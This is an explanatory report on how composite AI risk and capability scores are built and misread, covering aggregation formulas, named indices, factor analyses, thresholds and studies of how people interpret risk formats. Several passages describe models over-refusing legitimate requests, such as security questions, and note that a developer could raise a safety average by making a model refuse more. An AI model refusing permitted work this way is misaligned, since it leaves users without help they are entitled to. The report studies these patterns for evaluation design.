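# Composite AI risk and capability scores: how reviewers read them and whether showing the components helps

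## Composite scores and the ways they are misread

A composite score is one number or grade that a fixed rule computes from several separate measurements. Governments have dealt with such scores for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a 2006 review that lists more than 160, most of which rank countries. For an AI system, an evaluator might test a model on hacking skill and knowledge of dangerous biology, then use a formula to combine the results into a single risk score. Each measurement is a component, and the formula is the aggregation rule. A reviewer is anyone who must use the score to help reach a judgement, such as a regulator, a member of a company's safety board or a buyer.

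Reviewers want one number per model because it gives them far less to take in and lets them compare models at a glance. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on 18 AI models, most of them under several conditions. No safety board will read the raw results of a study that size. The OECD accepts that composites have these advantages, but it warns that they can invite simplistic conclusions and recommends using them to start a discussion. Reviewers of AI systems often have to go further and decide whether to approve something.

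### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models each have risk scores on three components, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is worse. "Autonomy" is the risk from a model acting for long stretches without supervision.

| | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | about 54.5 | 90 |

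The models tie under the arithmetic mean because B's low risk on autonomy exactly cancels its high risk on cyber. This is called compensation, the property of an aggregation rule that lets a good value on one component offset a bad value on another.

The geometric mean multiplies the components and takes the root, so B gets $(90 \times 60 \times 30)^{1/3} \approx 54.5$. Index builders often pick this rule because they want high scores to compensate less for low ones. The OECD gives the example of two countries that score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four indicators. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, offers the geometric mean for the same reason, because a value close to zero pulls the product down however good the other values are.

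This reasoning applies only when low scores are bad. On a risk scale, where low scores are good, the geometric mean does the opposite of what its builder wanted. It pulls the total towards low values, in this case B's 30 for autonomy, so the model with the worst single risk in the table looks *safer* than the model without it. It also rewards a developer more for reducing a mild risk than for reducing a severe one by the same amount. If B's developer cuts the cyber risk from 90 to 80, the total improves by about 2 points, but cutting autonomy, already the mildest risk, from 30 to 20 improves it by about 7. A model with scores of 95, 95 and 0 would get a total of 0, the best possible score.

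Inverting the scale before multiplying fixes this. Subtracting each risk from 100 gives safety values of 40, 40, 40 for A and 10, 40, 70 for B. Their geometric means are 40 and about 30.4, so B is now clearly the worse model. Some risk indices do use geometric means. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes one that combines natural and human-induced hazards in the disaster-risk index INFORM. A reviewer of any such index needs to find out whether its builders inverted the scale first.

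The maximum allows no compensation between components, which is why B gets 90. It also ignores every component except the worst, so a model at 90, 90, 90 would get the same score as B.

Changing the weights in an ordinary average cannot make it guarantee a minimum score on a critical dimension. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof for scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Suppose one system gets zero on a critical dimension of weight $w$ and full marks on everything else, so its weighted average is $1-w$. A rival gets the same score $b$ on every dimension, so its average is $b$. Whenever $b$ is below $1-w$, the first system ranks higher despite failing completely on the critical dimension. With three equal weights, for example, it scores 0.67 and beats a rival that scores 0.6 on every dimension. A reviewer with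 a hard limit should therefore check that limit on the component itself and use the composite only to rank the systems that pass.

Many readers would also misread the weights. In a weighted average, weights determine how much of a change in one component offsets a change in another. With equal weights in the table, ten points less autonomy risk make up for ten points more cyber risk. The OECD describes weights as essentially value judgements, and the choice of weights can change rankings. In the OECD's example index of technological achievement, South Korea ranks fifth under equal weights and second under weights that experts set by comparing indicators in pairs.

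### Four kinds of misreading

A misreading is a conclusion that the score does not support. This section separates four kinds, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

A reviewer can mistake a composite score for a probability. The 60 in the table is an average of test results, not a 60 per cent chance of anything. Some scores are probabilities, and reviewers can check their calibration, which is how closely they match what people observe in a given population under given conditions. If a forecaster gives a hundred events a 20 per cent chance each and about twenty of them happen, the forecasts are well calibrated. An average of test results can't be checked this way until somebody links levels of the score to observed outcomes.

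The label on a score can also mislead. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined how many underlying traits explain the differences between 134 language models on eight safety benchmarks. One trait accounted for 47 per cent of the variance. Three traits (strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context) accounted for 77 per cent, and strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. An average of the eight benchmarks might be called a safety score, but it would not measure a single property.

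A reviewer can also miss what the aggregation hides. Models A and B are the simplest example, and the benchmarks in the Fonseca Rivera study are a real one. Several of them reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while another rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on two of the refusal tests tended to do badly on the over-refusal test, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Since there are more refusal tests than over-refusal tests, a developer can raise a model's average by making it refuse more of everything. This makes the model less useful, but a reviewer who sees only the average would not know that.

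Double counting is adjusting a score for a fact that the score already includes. Suppose a reviewer reads an alarming report of B's performance on a hacking test and moves B's composite from 60 to 70. If that test is where the 90 for cyber came from, the reviewer has counted it twice. Now suppose instead that the reviewer knows the buyer will give B unsupervised access to a hospital network, which none of the tests covered. That is private information, meaning something with predictive value that the score does not use, and adjusting for it is right. The two cases feel identical to the reviewer, who in both knows something worrying and acts on it. Only a knowledge of the inputs separates them. (The OECD uses "double counting" for a builder's problem: two indicators that measure nearly the same thing give their common subject the sum of both weights. That is a fault in the score, whereas the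 reviewer's error can happen with a perfectly built one.)

The last kind of misreading is applying a score to conditions that weren't tested. Testing a model in English, as a chatbot without tools, reveals little about the same model running as an agent in another language. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues can reproduce the results of some benchmarks from roughly ten well-chosen questions, but they note that their method would need its own calibration and validation in each new setting. They also note that matching a long test's results with a short one does not show that either test predicts safety in deployment.

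### What a display can show

An ingredient display is any presentation that shows what lies behind a composite. Displays vary a good deal in how much they give away.

The most modest way to show a score's components is to name them, for example by stating that the score uses cyber, biology and autonomy tests. In principle, this is enough to prevent double counting if the names are specific, but it doesn't help readers tell A from B.

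A display can add the weights, or the contributions, which are the weights multiplied by the component values. A and B still look the same if only the weights (a third each) are added. Adding the contributions distinguishes them, because A's 60 is 20 + 20 + 20 and B's is 30 + 20 + 10. The OECD recommends showing contributions as stacked bars, among other formats.

Component values are the measurements themselves, usually converted to a common scale. In one OECD chart, Finland scores 74 on the technology index and Japan scores 70, which looks like a near tie. But their component scores differ widely: Finland has 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan has 100 for patents and 21 for internet use.

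Adjustable weights let the reviewer change the formula and see how the scores change. Emmerson and colleagues built a dashboard with a slider for how much a model's capability counts. In the example, putting half the weight on cyber and a quarter on each of the others moves B to 67.5, worse than A. Putting half on autonomy instead moves B to 52.5, better than A. A stays at 60 in both cases. The tie between them depended on the weights, and a reviewer who tries the slider for a minute will probably notice this.

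Reviewers need a description of the test conditions to judge whether the tests resemble the use they have in mind, and none of these displays provides one.

### How researchers measure misreading

Whether a display reduces misreading depends partly on what researchers count as misreading, and they have measured it in several ways.

Comprehension questions have right answers, so they can reveal whether people misunderstand what a composite score means. Examples include whether a score of 60 means a 60 per cent chance of harm, and which model has the higher cyber risk or whether it is impossible to tell from the composite. However, a person can answer all the questions correctly and then ignore the answers when making a decision.

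Measuring prediction error comes closer to testing how people use a score. The researcher asks people to estimate a quantity whose true value is known or can be observed later, and records how far off they are. Someone who sees only B's composite and guesses 60 for its cyber risk is off by 30.

Decision quality is harder to measure, because a good decision can turn out badly. Researchers often define appropriate reliance on an AI system as accepting its correct recommendations and rejecting its incorrect ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the advice more. Yet a count of their errors attributes most of the loss to accepting bad advice, which suggests they should have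 followed it less.

Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same cases. The rational baseline is the expected payoff from always following either the person's own judgement or the AI, whichever is better overall. The rational benchmark is the expected payoff of someone who sees both recommendations and the details of the case, knows how likely each recommendation is to be right, and picks the better one every time. The difference between these payoffs is the most that combining the person's judgement with the AI's could add.

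In an invented example, a reviewer disagrees with the verdict that a score implies for each of 100 models, and exactly one of the two is right each time. The score is right on 90 per cent of the 50 ordinary chatbots and 40 per cent of the 50 agents with unusual tools. Always following the score gets 65 right and always following one's own verdict gets 35, so the baseline is 65. Following the score on the chatbots and one's own verdict on the agents gets 75, which is the benchmark. A real reviewer who follows the score on 45 chatbots and 35 agents can expect to get 64 right, one fewer than the baseline. An ideal reviewer who also had to follow the score 80 times would get 69. Of the 11 correct decisions the real reviewer loses relative to the benchmark, 6 are lost by following the score too often (reliance loss) and 5 by following it on the wrong models (discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues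 divide both losses by the difference between benchmark and baseline, here 10, to make experiments comparable.

The split between reliance loss and discrimination loss matters for the design of displays. In one of the three experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers suspected that explanations failed to improve results because people over-relied on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Making those people more suspicious of the AI would therefore have helped little; they needed to know when it tended to fail. In another of the experiments, on spotting fake hotel reviews, stating the AI's accuracy produced a smaller discrimination loss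 than highlighting the words behind its verdict, with about the same reliance loss. That experiment was poorly suited to this purpose, though, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their opinions.

The framework covers only a choice between two recommendations, whereas a reviewer with a numerical risk estimate can move part of the way towards a score. Some people average their estimate and the score with the same weight in every case, a habit known as naive advice weighting. The framework's benchmark is an estimate. For their main comparisons, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound, which makes the gap between people and the ideal look as large as possible, but they report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions.

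The framework assumes that an ideal decision-maker who already has the details of the case and the AI's recommendation gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. By the same logic, showing contributions and component values helps an ideal reviewer only if he or she had only the composite before. That is usually the case with AI scores, which is why B's 90 is new information. Real people may benefit from a display that contains nothing new because it makes them look at the information, but that benefit depends on their attention, and only an experiment can establish it.

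The easiest way to measure whether people understand a score is to ask them. It is also the weakest, because there is no right answer to check against and people who misread a score usually don't know it. Someone who reads 60 as a 60 per cent chance of disaster will still say that the score's meaning is clear. Emmerson and colleagues gave a questionnaire of this kind to 21 volunteers and acknowledge that it can show only perceived intelligibility. Twenty volunteers reported that they understood what the score represents, and 10 reported that they understood what it does not represent.

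## How AI capability and risk scores are built

Three composite scores in current use have different formulas. The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from a statistical fit, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, and the Systemic Risk Index is a geometric mean of safety and capability. The Systemic Risk Index takes its capability figures from Artificial Analysis, so any peculiarities in those figures affect it too.

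### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Within years or even months, the best models get nearly every question on an AI benchmark right, so it can no longer separate them. Evaluators then move to harder tests, which older models may never take. Plain averages are a poor way to compare models that took different tests, since 60 on a hard test may reflect more ability than 90 on an easy one. The same problem exists within a single test, because averaging the answers treats every question as equally difficult, as Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*.

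Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. The research organisation Epoch AI uses their method for its index, with newer data and a different range of numbers. The model is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50 per cent. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how fast scores rise as capability increases, and it is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

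Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 23 and 88 per cent. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, it predicts 83 and 93 per cent. The gap in capability is the same in both cases, but the scores differ much less on the easier benchmark.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce those scores. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because the method depends on overlapping benchmarks. If two models have no benchmarks in common, the method can compare them only through other models that were tested on some of each one's benchmarks.

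The data do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore chose an easy benchmark, WinoGrande, as their reference and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A different reference would have given different numbers. This makes ratios between scores meaningless, so GPT-5's score of 2.65 does not make it 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4, which scores 1.60. Differences are safer to interpret. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half as far above GPT-4.

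Ho and colleagues write that it is unclear what a single score, such as a capabilities score of 3, means. Comparing it with the gaps between familiar models helps only partly, because people's impressions of a model also depend on its speed and price, which the fit does not include. They also translate scores into METR's time horizon (roughly, how long people need for tasks that a model can just about do), but they call this fairly speculative.

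The index has no stated weights, but the choice of benchmarks acts as a weighting. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect count it twice in the fit, even if the questions stayed the same. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, which would favour models that are good at them.

In this index too, high scores compensate for low ones, so a model that does better than predicted on coding and worse than predicted on images gets a capability score somewhere in between. Some Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The index is useful for long trends and broad rankings, but a buyer who needs a model to work with images should look at the image benchmarks.

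### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs every evaluation in its index itself, so it doesn't need to fill gaps with a statistical fit and takes a weighted average. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine components in the current version, 5.0.1 of November 2026, grouped into four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The table compares the weights with those of version 4.3, from September.

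| Component | What it tests | Weight in v4.3 | Weight in v5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects with many files | 15% | 15% |
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks | 10% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long documents | 10% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computer work through text commands | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | – |
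| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | – | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge, and not making things up | 15% | 15% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 10% | – |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions on reasoning and knowledge | – | 10% |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 10% | 10% (new edition) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work through text commands | – | 15% |

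A composite score can be a simple average of category scores. In an example from Raschka, who tracks these scores on his website, Mistral Large 4 gets 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category, for an average of 26.0.

Each component has to be put on a common scale before the weights in the table are applied. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess rankings. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points becomes 5 points on the component and, at a weight of 15 per cent, 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead worth 1.5 points. The choice of range therefore acts as a second weight, which few readers will think to look for.

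Some components have their own strict scoring rules. A model scores zero on an AutomationBench task if it breaks a single guardrail, however many of the task's objectives it completes. But the index averages those zeros with the model's other results, so a high physics score can still offset them.

Scores from different versions of the same index aren't comparable. In August, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1, the highest of any model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, it scored 51 on version 4.3. Claude Fable 5 fell from 60 on version 4.1 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 50 on version 4.3. The scores fell because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, not because the models had become worse. It had added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, removed a set of graduate-level science questions, and replaced two other tests with harder or broader ones.

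GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, two points ahead of Opus 5 on the same version. Anyone who compared that 53 with Opus 5's 63 from August would wrongly conclude that Astra was ten points behind. Subtracting a fixed amount from the old scores wouldn't correct this, because how much each model's score changes depends on how it does on the tests that were added or removed. Version 5.0 followed in October, and half of its weight comes from tests that weren't in version 4.3, counting the new edition of CritPt as a new test.

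Even within one version, models with different strengths can get the same score. Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra both lead version 4.3 with a score of 53, but Artificial Analysis notes that their strengths differ. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, while Astra did better on AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench. Astra scored 59.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench and Fable scored 52.0. Terminal-Bench makes up 10 per cent of the index, so this seven-point lead adds about 0.7 points to Astra's index score relative to Fable's.

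Readers can use the score to compare models scored on the same version, for work mostly in English and mostly with text. A high score means that a model is good at the tasks in the table. The score doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, including whether it would use these skills to help an attacker.

### The Systemic Risk Index

Emmerson and colleagues built the Systemic Risk Index, a dashboard hosted by EuroSafeAI, to bring these two matters together. It covers the four risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI prioritises: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Higher scores indicate greater safety.

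Each model gets six versions of every test item. The first is the published wording, which doesn't count towards the score because the model may have memorised it in training. Four others change the wording, formality or framing of the request, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. The sixth puts the request into a simulated workplace, with documents, a conversation history and some pressure to finish the task.

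The dashboard can then summarise the results in two ways. In the average view, the four rewrites together count for half and the simulated workplace for the other half. In the worst-case view, each item counts only with its lowest score across these five versions, and the index averages the lowest scores. Switching from the first view to the second cost the 18 models between 14.8 and 36.6 points. Three of them had almost the same average:

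| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.31 | 49.28 | 23.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |

Some fall is expected, because a model's worst-case score can't be higher than its average, but the size of the fall is informative. Suppose one model fails one of the four rewrites of every item and passes the other three. Its average is 75 and its worst-case score is 0. A second model fails all four rewrites of a quarter of the items and passes everything else, so its average and worst-case scores are both 75. Anyone who tries a few phrasings can get past the first model on any subject, while the second fails only on a fixed set of items that a developer could find and fix. If attackers can retry as often as they like, the worst-case score is more relevant than the average.

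Emmerson and colleagues asked a human rater, who didn't know how the items had been produced, whether 96 of the rewritten items still tested the same harm as the originals. The rater said 83 per cent did overall, but only 67 per cent of the manipulation items did. Part of the fall on manipulation may therefore come from questions that no longer tested the same harm.

The worst-case view still averages the four risks, despite its name. The overall scores on the dashboard match a plain mean of the four category scores, so loss of control has a quarter of the weight. That category is based on one benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions on topics such as whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems. A model's answers to these questions are weak evidence of what it would do.

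The choice of tests can affect a score more than how they are weighted. Anthropic's CBRN score of 85.7 is the mean of its scores on two benchmarks, 94.4 and 77.0, which measure whether its models refuse dangerous requests. The dashboard also shows a third benchmark, WMDP, which measures whether a model knows hazardous facts, but the grade excludes it. Anthropic scores 8.1 on WMDP, and every other developer scores below 10. Including it with equal weight would cut Anthropic's CBRN score to 59.8. Emmerson and colleagues left it out because they wanted this part of the index to reflect behaviour, so a reader would be wrong to take "CBRN: A−" to mean that the model knows little about weapons.

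Emmerson and colleagues also left over-refusal out of the risk score. Anthropic, which has the best overall score, gets 54.6 on a test of answering legitimate security questions, while Mistral, which has the worst, gets 98.8. They note that a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber offence if only refusal counted, so they display the over-refusal test. But adding it to a risk score would make little sense, because unhelpfulness isn't a systemic risk. Artificial Analysis has since announced a Safety Index that combines the two, so its score doesn't measure risk alone.

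### Adding capability to a risk score

A model that readily agrees to help with a cyberattack is less worrying if it is too weak to be of any use. The Systemic Risk Index allows for this with the formula

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w}$$

where $s$ is the safety score, $c$ is the model's score on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user sets with a slider. This is a weighted geometric mean of two values that are both higher for safer models, so it avoids the trap of taking a geometric mean of risks.

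Suppose one model refuses most harmful requests ($s=80$) but is very capable ($c=60$), while a second refuses fewer ($s=65$) but is less capable ($c=30$).

| | $w=0$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80 | 56.6 | 40 |
| Second model | 65 | 67.5 | 70 |

At $w=0$ only safety counts, and the first model leads by 15 points. At $w=0.5$ the second leads by about 11, and the two tie at roughly $w=0.27$. Further testing can't settle which side of 0.27 a reviewer should choose, because the choice depends on how much restraint the reviewer expects from a capable model before trusting it, and on how likely someone is to get around that restraint. At $w=1$ the safety tests no longer count, and the model rated safest is the least capable one.

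Another problem is that $c$ measures general skill at office work, coding and science, whereas the danger depends on particular skills, such as finding security flaws. A model that is mediocre overall could still be excellent at the one skill an attacker needs.

Because the formula uses the capability score, a new version of the capability index also changes risk scores. Suppose a model has a safety score of 80 and its capability score drops from 63 to 51, as Claude Opus 5's did between versions of the capability index. At $w=0.5$, its risk score would rise from 54.4 to 62.6, making it seem about eight points safer although neither the model nor its safety tests had changed.

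The index can be used to compare how readily models go along with harmful requests when the wording and setting vary. Emmerson and colleagues say it is neither a complete measure of systemic risk nor a measure of legal compliance.

### Can one number stand for many benchmarks?

Averaging loses little information if the components rise and fall together. For example, if models that are good at coding are always good at physics, a single number is a fair summary of both. Researchers test whether components move together with factor analysis, which looks for hidden traits that would explain why scores on different tests are correlated.

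Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, ran two such tests on data that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data cover 421 configurations (models at particular settings, such as a level of reasoning effort) on 12 benchmarks. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools.

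Zhu first tested how many factors explain more of the variation than would be expected from random data, and found one. When he extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks share. The economic benchmarks didn't form a separate factor under the rule he had fixed in advance.

In a second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple mean of the others explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement is small, but its 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. It also appeared when he hid most of the non-economic benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to economic tasks. The three factors predicted better than the mean with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but the mean did better with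 methods that use decision trees.

Both results can be true. One index captures most of the differences between these models, but the other benchmarks contain a little information that it misses. Zhu concludes that leaderboards should also report the benchmarks separately. He also found that the main factor closely tracks release date, so a ranking of models from different years is largely a ranking by age. For a buyer choosing between current models, the information the index misses may matter more than the reader would expect from the 77 per cent figure.

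Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard. They used the models' answers to individual questions to compare six possible factor structures. A single general factor did reasonably well, but they preferred a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure was better at predicting answers they had held back, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They reject both the idea that the leaderboard measures one thing and the idea that it measures six unrelated things.

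They then ranked the models again by the general factor alone, after statistically removing the influence of such things as who had submitted the model. The new order correlated with the old one at 0.86, which sounds reassuring. But of the models in the original top 1 per cent, which must have numbered around forty, only one stayed there. About 90 per cent of models remained within the top tenth. A reviewer can probably trust such a leaderboard to separate strong models from weak ones, but should put little weight on who is first. (The new ranking isn't the truth either. It depends on the statistical model, and it demotes by design any model whose position came from skill at one benchmark.)

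Many of those 4,000 models are variants of a few originals, and they include few of the frontier models in Zhu's data. Despite this difference, the two studies agree on the main point, that a strong general factor explains much, but not all, of the variation in scores.

The general factor looks weaker for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks. In Zhu's capability data, the first component accounts for 79 per cent of the total variance, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got 47 per cent for a single trait across eight safety benchmarks. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an average loses more information about safety than about capability. This matters because a hidden weakness does the most harm in safety.

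### Separate thresholds for each risk

The alternative is to set a limit for each risk rather than combine them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, has separate thresholds for different areas of risk, so a high level in cyber counts as high whatever the model's level in biology.

The main argument for setting a minimum score for each risk is that strong safeguards against one harm don't make up for weak safeguards against another. Refusing to help with nerve agents does nothing for the victims of a cyberattack. xAI and Z.ai have nearly the same overall score on the Systemic Risk Index, at 59.6 and 59.3. But xAI scores 71.2 for cyber offence and 41.4 for manipulation, while Z.ai scores 61.1 and 48.1. Only Z.ai would pass a minimum of 45 for manipulation, and only xAI would pass a minimum of 65 for cyber offence, so the overall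 scores don't help a regulator who cares about one of these risks in particular.

Thresholds also require people to decide in advance what they would refuse to accept. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, which argues for such limits in a different field, recommends setting them before anyone looks at the results. It also recommends comparing the limit with a cautious upper estimate of the error rate instead of the observed rate, because zero observed failures doesn't mean zero risk. If a model has a true failure rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. A model with a failure rate of almost 3 per cent would still get through 100 tests without a failure one time in twenty. To support a limit of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, an evaluator needs 299 tests with no failures.

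Averaging category scores into a composite reduces random error. If each of four category scores has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 2. Separate thresholds have the opposite effect, because each additional one is another chance to fail by bad luck. If an acceptable model has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing each of ten independent thresholds, it has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one.

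Thresholds also treat near misses strangely, since a model that is one point inside every limit passes, while one that is far inside three limits and one point outside the fourth fails. They also can't rank the models that pass, and most buyers want a ranking. A composite seems better for buyers comparing capability, where the tests largely agree with one another, but thresholds seem clearly better for a regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, provided each one is based on enough tests.

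A threshold on a category score still relies on averaging. Anthropic's 73.3 for cyber offence is the mean of its scores on three benchmarks, 93.8, 73.4 and 52.6. The lowest comes from requests for offensive cyber capability, where a complete answer with working code is the worst result. Anthropic would pass a minimum of 60 for cyber offence as a whole but fail if the same minimum applied to each benchmark. Whoever sets the threshold still has to decide, for every category, which kinds of failure can be offset by better results on other benchmarks.

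## What readers take a score to mean

Jurors and doctors draw different conclusions from the same test result depending on whether they see it as a label, a probability, a rank or a comparison with a typical case. The experiments on this concern crime and illness, where researchers know roughly how often the bad outcome happens. Reviewers of AI systems usually lack such a figure, so they have even less to check their interpretation against.

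### One offender in three formats

In an experiment published in 2014, Varela and colleagues gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a tutorial on the Static-99R, a tool for estimating the risk that a sex offender will offend again. The participants then read about a hypothetical offender with a score of either 1 or 6, presented in one of three formats. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* summarises the experiment.

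| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 | Did readers rate the 6 as riskier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Low" risk | "High" risk | Yes |
| Relative risk | Three-quarters of the typical sex offender's rate | 2.91 times the typical rate | No significant difference |
| Reoffending rate | Five-year rearrest rate of 9.4% | Five-year rearrest rate of 31.2% | No significant difference |

The high scorer's risk is more than three times the low scorer's in both numerical formats. Yet participants rated the two only slightly differently when they read the relative risks, and almost the same when they read the rates.

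The participants' prior beliefs probably explain part of this. Across all the formats and scores, 95 per cent of them thought the man would commit another sexual offence within five years, whereas the reoffending rate in pooled studies is about 11.5 per cent. Someone who is nearly certain that he will reoffend may see both 9.4 and 31.2 per cent as low, or as wrong.

Another possible reason is that participants had trouble with numbers. Almost 80 per cent of those who read that the man's rate was three-quarters of the typical offender's said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend. Overestimating the typical rate can't explain this, because someone who believes that 80 per cent of sex offenders reoffend should put this man at 60 per cent, which is still below the others. These participants must have ignored or misunderstood the ratio.

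The labels did help people tell the two offenders apart, but only by giving them someone else's conclusion. The rate behind the label also depends on the comparison group. The 31.2 per cent for a score of 6 comes from a group of high-risk offenders. The estimate for the same score from routine samples, which the tool's handbook recommends for most evaluations, is 14.7 per cent. A juror who hears only "High" can't know which figure applies.

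Labels can also make people overestimate how likely an outcome is. Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, asked 155 people who had served on criminal juries to judge a hypothetical defendant's risk of violence. The participants' estimates were highest when the testimony gave no absolute reoffending rate. Those who heard only that the defendant was "medium risk", or only which interventions he needed, severely overestimated the likelihood of violence. Adding visual aids or examples of base rates (how often the outcome happens in general) to the numbers made no difference.

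The two experiments are compatible. A label can help people rank cases while leaving them to guess the probabilities. Regulators who hear that one AI model is "high risk" and another "low risk" will probably rank the two correctly, but the number of disasters they expect from the first will depend mostly on what they already thought about AI. Giving a number leaves less room for guessing, though Varela's participants show that people with strong expectations can disregard the number.

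### Absolute and relative scales

A relative scale places a case among other cases, while an absolute scale gives an amount, such as a probability or a number of months. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with 51 American cancer doctors. Each doctor read the cases of three patients with advanced lung cancer. For each patient, the doctor estimated how long the patient would live, read a one-sentence prediction from an algorithm, and then estimated again.

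| What the doctors had read | Estimates that counted as accurate |
|---|---|
| The case only | 54.9% |
| The case and a relative prediction, such as "intermediate" compared with the doctor's other patients | 56.8% |
| The case and an absolute prediction, such as 18 to 24 months | 82.3% |
| The case and both predictions | 88.2% |

The design favoured the absolute prediction, which looks far better in the results. The algorithm was hypothetical, and the researchers centred its range on the benchmark they used to define accuracy. For a patient with a benchmark of 21 months, doctors read "18 to 24 months", and any answer from about 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, so a doctor who copied the algorithm was counted as accurate. The experiment shows that many doctors will adopt a number they are given, but not how they would treat a wrong one.

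The relative prediction's failure is easier to interpret. A doctor who learns that a patient's prognosis is intermediate still has to translate this into months, and the doctors' translations were about as inaccurate as their unaided estimates. The confidence interval runs from 11 points worse to 15 points better, so a moderate benefit is possible. Similarly, a buyer who learns that an AI model leads an index by two points still has to work out how often it will fail at the buyer's own task.

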